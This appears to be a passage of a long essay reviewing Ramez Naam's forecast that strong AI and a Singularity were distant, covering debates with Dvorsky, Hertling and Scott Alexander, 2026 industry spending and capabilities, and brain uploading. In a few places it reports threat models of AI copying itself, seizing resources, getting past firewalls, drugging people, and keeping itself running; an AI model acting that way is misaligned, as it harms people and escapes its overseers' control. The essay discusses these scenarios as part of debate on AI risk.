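A hard takeoff requires each round of improvement to take less time than the last, and one model training another doesn't show that this is happening. The chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers just to maintain its old pace, and AI may be supplying the same kind of extra work, as Naam would expect. But as long as people supervise the research, AI is only partly responsible for its own improvement, as computers were at Intel. Even a steady pace now therefore couldn't show what will happen if AI takes over the rest of the work.

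## The claim that nobody has a reason to build strong AI

AI can take over AI research only if somebody first builds a machine that can do it, and in 2014 Naam doubted that anybody was trying very hard. In the summary at the top of his updated essay, he says that "very little strong AI work is happening" and attributes this to a lack of incentives.

Naam expected this to continue because nobody knew how to make a sentient machine, companies had nothing to gain from one, and the ethical questions would slow research. He found the approach of his friend Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, very promising, but wanted to see it work first. To show how little demand there was, he asked whether readers would want a self-driving car, or a toaster, with its own opinions. Such a car might ask for a raise or refuse to drive into certain neighbourhoods. The ethical questions included whether a sentient machine's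 makers could switch it off, experiment on it, or deny it privacy or a vote.

The AI of the day was consistent with Naam's claim. IBM's Watson beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Naam thought it was no closer to sentience than Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997. He didn't think Watson was particularly intelligent, just very fast with the buzzer and supplied with a lot of obscure facts.

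### Sentience and intelligence

Naam is probably right that there is no market for cars that refuse to go where their owners ask. But a car that could reason as well as its owner and still went where he asked would be valuable. Naam's conclusion that nobody has a reason to build strong AI therefore follows only if general reasoning brings a will with it, and his own examples count against that. He points out that people once thought a machine would have to be sentient to play chess, prove theorems or recognise speech, and they were wrong each time. General reasoning could easily turn out not to require sentience either.

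Other sceptics also confused intelligence with consciousness. In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) used the label "Consciousness confusion" for replies to the AI researcher David Buchanan and the philosopher John Searle. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury called intelligence and sentience "two totally different things" on the radio programme Science Friday.

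Dvorsky raised the objection with Naam in their 2014 debate. He was worried about narrow but powerful AI, which Naam already believed in. He said that sentience and human-like general reasoning weren't the issue, and that he didn't see why people kept bringing them up. He imagined a world full of expert systems, some badly programmed and some with the goal of improving or copying themselves, all competing for resources too fast for people to follow. These systems could make "a colossal mistake" without feeling anything.

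This answers the question that opens Naam's update, whether AI is a threat, better than it answers his claim about dates, because dangerous expert systems could arrive long before strong AI. Naam agreed that the risks were real, but said people already lived with botnets, malware and high-frequency trading, and had built firewalls and filters against them. Dvorsky thought a superintelligent AI would get past such defences, and cited the Stuxnet computer worm as an early sign of what was coming.

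In the same debate Naam described a strong incentive to build machines that act on their own. Military drones had human pilots, who reacted slowly and relied on radio signals that an enemy could jam. He expected the first country to deploy autonomous drones to gain a battlefield advantage, so autonomy would be "evolutionarily selected for". This closely resembles Vinge's argument from competition. An autonomous drone doesn't need feelings, but people will evidently pay for machines that make their own decisions when a rival might get them first.

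### Hertling on demand, ethics and preparation

Hertling accepted that nobody knew how to build a sentient machine, but he didn't expect this to last. Inventors had studied gliders for nearly a century before the Wright brothers flew with an engine, and AI might be missing a comparable invention. Evolution had also produced sentience without any theory of how to do it. The comparison with evolution has held up well for intelligence. Today's models get their abilities from training on huge amounts of data, and their makers still can't fully explain how they work, so ignorance was less of an obstacle than Naam supposed. Nobody can say whether the same is true of sentience, because there is no agreed test for it.

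Hertling also said that billions of dollars were already going into artificial general intelligence. He cited the US BRAIN project and Europe's Human Brain Project, but these were poor examples because both were mainly neuroscience projects.

He was more convincing about what customers want. When he asked a conference audience who would like Data, the android from *Star Trek*, as a friend, more than half raised their hands. He expected lonely old people to want artificial companions, and others to choose an artificial psychologist for confidentiality, convenience and cost. He also used Naam's example of a car to argue the opposite point, since passengers want a car to use its initiative to find a faster route, avoid an accident, or perhaps go around a dangerous neighbourhood. A customer-service program likewise has to please the customer while keeping costs down.

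Hertling says that all this requires "something like opinions and sentience", which is Naam's mistake in reverse. A chess program pursues a goal flexibly, but nobody thinks it feels bad about losing. Hertling's examples still show a demand for machines with goals and initiative, and that demand is enough incentive to build general AI.

Hertling observed that moral problems had not stopped people from building nuclear bombs, bioweapons or the internal combustion engine. But those inventions harm people, and Naam was asking about harm to the machine itself. Livestock are a closer comparison. Most people accept that pigs can suffer, and farmers still raise hundreds of millions of them. So Hertling seems right that moral problems won't stop people from building strong AI, even if his examples don't quite support it.

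Hertling's last complaint was that a society that believed Naam's argument would be less likely to watch AI's progress or try to reduce its risks. He allowed that the Singularity might be a hundred years off instead of twenty or thirty, but he thought even a modest chance of general AI justified doing both. He imagined an AI that drugged people to make them happier and less destructive, or one that crashed and took the electrical grid down with it.

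None of this is evidence about when a Singularity will happen, and Naam could hardly pretend to expect one soon because it might be useful to do so. But it is a fair criticism of the update, where Naam asks whether AI is a threat and answers "Not anytime soon." A distant threat can still need early work if the precautions take decades to develop.

### The 2015 post and Alexander's list

In May 2015 Naam made his case on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He objected that Musk, Hawking and Gates did not work in AI research, and he quoted four AI researchers. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". Michael Littman of Brown University worried about algorithmic traders and oversensitive power grids, but thought it unrealistic that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on people.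 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of research, said that most people who asked what would stop a superintelligence from removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers. Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu said that few people he talked to thought the field was on a path to sentience. Naam then repeated the passage about the car word for word.

Etzioni's remark undermines that passage. If a machine can be highly intelligent without a will of its own, people's dislike of wilful machines is no reason to avoid building intelligent ones.

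In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published the same month, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that Naam had cherry-picked the sceptics whom every other article quoted. Alexander listed ten eminent living researchers who had made several strong statements about a near-term Singularity or extreme risk from superintelligence, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the classic AI textbook, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He also added Good and Alan Turing.

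Alexander was answering the Marginal Revolution post and doesn't discuss the mathematics in Naam's essay. Muehlhauser accurately filed Alexander's reply under "Mainstream acceptance of AI risks". Alexander agreed that human-level AI was nowhere near and that nobody had an obvious path to it. One of Alexander's ten, Marcus Hutter, expected faster computers to bring a "speed explosion" but not necessarily an intelligence explosion, which is partly Naam's view.

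Like Hertling, Alexander thought the real disagreement was about when to start preparing, and he thought even this disagreement was small. LeCun had said elsewhere that people should design precautions against an AI uprising even if the risk was very unlikely and very distant.

Alexander addresses the substance of Etzioni's claim in only one sentence, saying that anyone who has read Bostrom knows that computers creating their own goals is "exactly the problem". The argument behind this is that an AI with almost any goal will do better if it keeps running and acquires more resources, so it has a reason to pursue both even if nobody gave it a will of its own.

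Shane Legg, also on the list, had co-founded DeepMind to build general AI. Google bought the company for about $500 million in January 2014, a few weeks before Naam's essay appeared. Legg and his co-founders made it a condition of the sale that Google set up an AI ethics board. So at least one investor was willing to pay for strong AI and accept some ethical scrutiny.

### How the forecast has fared

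"Very little strong AI work" was a reasonable description of the industry in 2014, but it is now wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October 2024 that "powerful market forces" drive the development of AI. That same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence could arrive "in a few thousand days", according to Scientific American. In his introduction to Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith reported that OpenAI prioritizes AI that can do AI research over models that sell. Naam had expected companies to put models that sell first.

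Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole year total $720–740 billion. At that rate, the four companies together spend what Google paid for DeepMind about every six hours, though not all of the money is for AI, and some of the AI share goes on running existing products.

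AI capabilities have also grown. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on an AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. There are seven of these famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. Whether these systems count as strong AI depends on how general their reasoning has to be, but they are far more capable than the quiz machines and search engines on which Naam based his forecast.

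Naam's forecast of demand for an AI secretary was much more accurate. He said the secretary could be "all artifice", and companies now sell such assistants without first solving the problem of sentience. But an assistant that can handle any instruction needs general reasoning, so the demand he predicted gave companies the incentive he thought they lacked.

People disagree about whether these assistants are all artifice. In 2022 Google fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who had said publicly that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and most researchers thought he was mistaken. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance that the language models of the time were conscious at less than 10%, but he took the possibility much more seriously for their successors. Asking the models doesn't help much, because they learned from human writing and can talk about feelings whether or not they have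 any.

The ethical questions have not noticeably slowed research. Anthropic began a research programme on the welfare of its models in 2025. It let some of them end abusive conversations and promised to preserve the models it retires. This partly addresses Naam's question about switching a machine off, and the promise costs the company little to keep.

Calls to slow AI down did grow in 2026, but mostly because people worried about what AI might do to humans. Naam had expected them to worry about how humans might treat AI. Jack Clark reports that about 1,337 employees, including senior people from all the major Western laboratories, asked the US government to help pace AI progress. Smith says that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about self-improving AI and whether to slow down to prevent an intelligence explosion. Naam was writing about an AI that "truly is sentient",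 though, and attitudes could change if people came to agree that one exists.

### Uploading

Uploading would copy a mind that already works, so nobody would have to design one. Naam says the best scanners that leave the brain intact can't resolve anything smaller than about 10,000 neurons, and he sees no sign that they will resolve single synapses within a century. His friend Kenneth Hayworth had built a machine at Harvard that could resolve them, but it worked on brain tissue preserved in plastic and cut into slices 30 nanometres thick.

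Nobody knows how much detail a working copy of a brain needs. The simulations Naam discusses left out the receptors that drugs act on, the glial cells that he says outnumber neurons, and the electric fields through which neurons affect their neighbours. He asks whether such a simulation could get drunk on virtual wine.

Naam's main example is a simulation of 1.6 billion neurons, roughly the size of a cat's brain, which he attributes to IBM's "Blue Brain" project. Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California ran it in 2009. Blue Brain was a separate project in Lausanne, Switzerland, that used an IBM supercomputer. Because of this mix-up, Naam criticises Blue Brain for its simple neurons, although it modelled the branching shapes and electrical behaviour of neurons in detail. Blue Brain's director, Henry Markram, publicly attacked Modha's claim to have simulated a cat-scale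 brain, partly because the simulated neurons were too simple.

Naam's hardware estimate looks sound, if a little cautious. By his figures, a human brain has about 11 times as many synapses as the simulation and about 60 times as many neurons, and the simulation ran 600 times too slowly. Simulating a human brain in real time would therefore take roughly 7,000 to 40,000 times as much computing power. At a hundredfold improvement every ten years, computers would reach that level 19 to 23 years after 2009, between 2028 and 2032, while Naam says 2035 to 2040. Supercomputers have kept up that pace so far. The fastest in November 2024 was about a thousand times as fast as the fastest in November 2009.

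Brain mapping has much further to go. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. Both groups still had to slice the tissue to map it.

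Researchers have also started to run such maps as simulations. A model built from the fly map, with very simple neurons, correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. At least for simple behaviour, then, the wiring may matter more and the finer detail less than Naam feared. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with nearly ten million detailed neurons. They built it from data on mouse brains in general, so it is not a copy of any particular mouse's brain.

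### Naam's views in 2026

Naam now accepts that companies are working hard on strong AI, and that AI is already helping to improve itself. In his guest post of September 2026, though, he estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

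Smith sums up the post in four points: AI can automate only short pieces of AI research, each gain in capability speeds up the research by less than the last, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money, and progress shows no sign of accelerating. None of these points concerns incentives. Naam still sees money as a limit on AI, but he now doubts that companies can spend enough, whereas in 2014 he thought they would not want to.

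Evidence against the claim about acceleration soon appeared. In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two years, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

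In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. This doubt applies to Hertling's earlier point that people could copy the first human-level AI everywhere, because the copies would achieve much less if they worked together badly.

On safety, Naam wants AI to be widely available, while many people who worry about AI risk would prefer a few models under tight control. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, calls concentration of power the greatest risk, a view that draws on his family's stories of life under an Egyptian dictatorship. He told Dvorsky something similar in 2014, using the example of cheap DNA sequencing. It might help terrorists make a biological weapon, but it also lets doctors in the field identify a new virus quickly.
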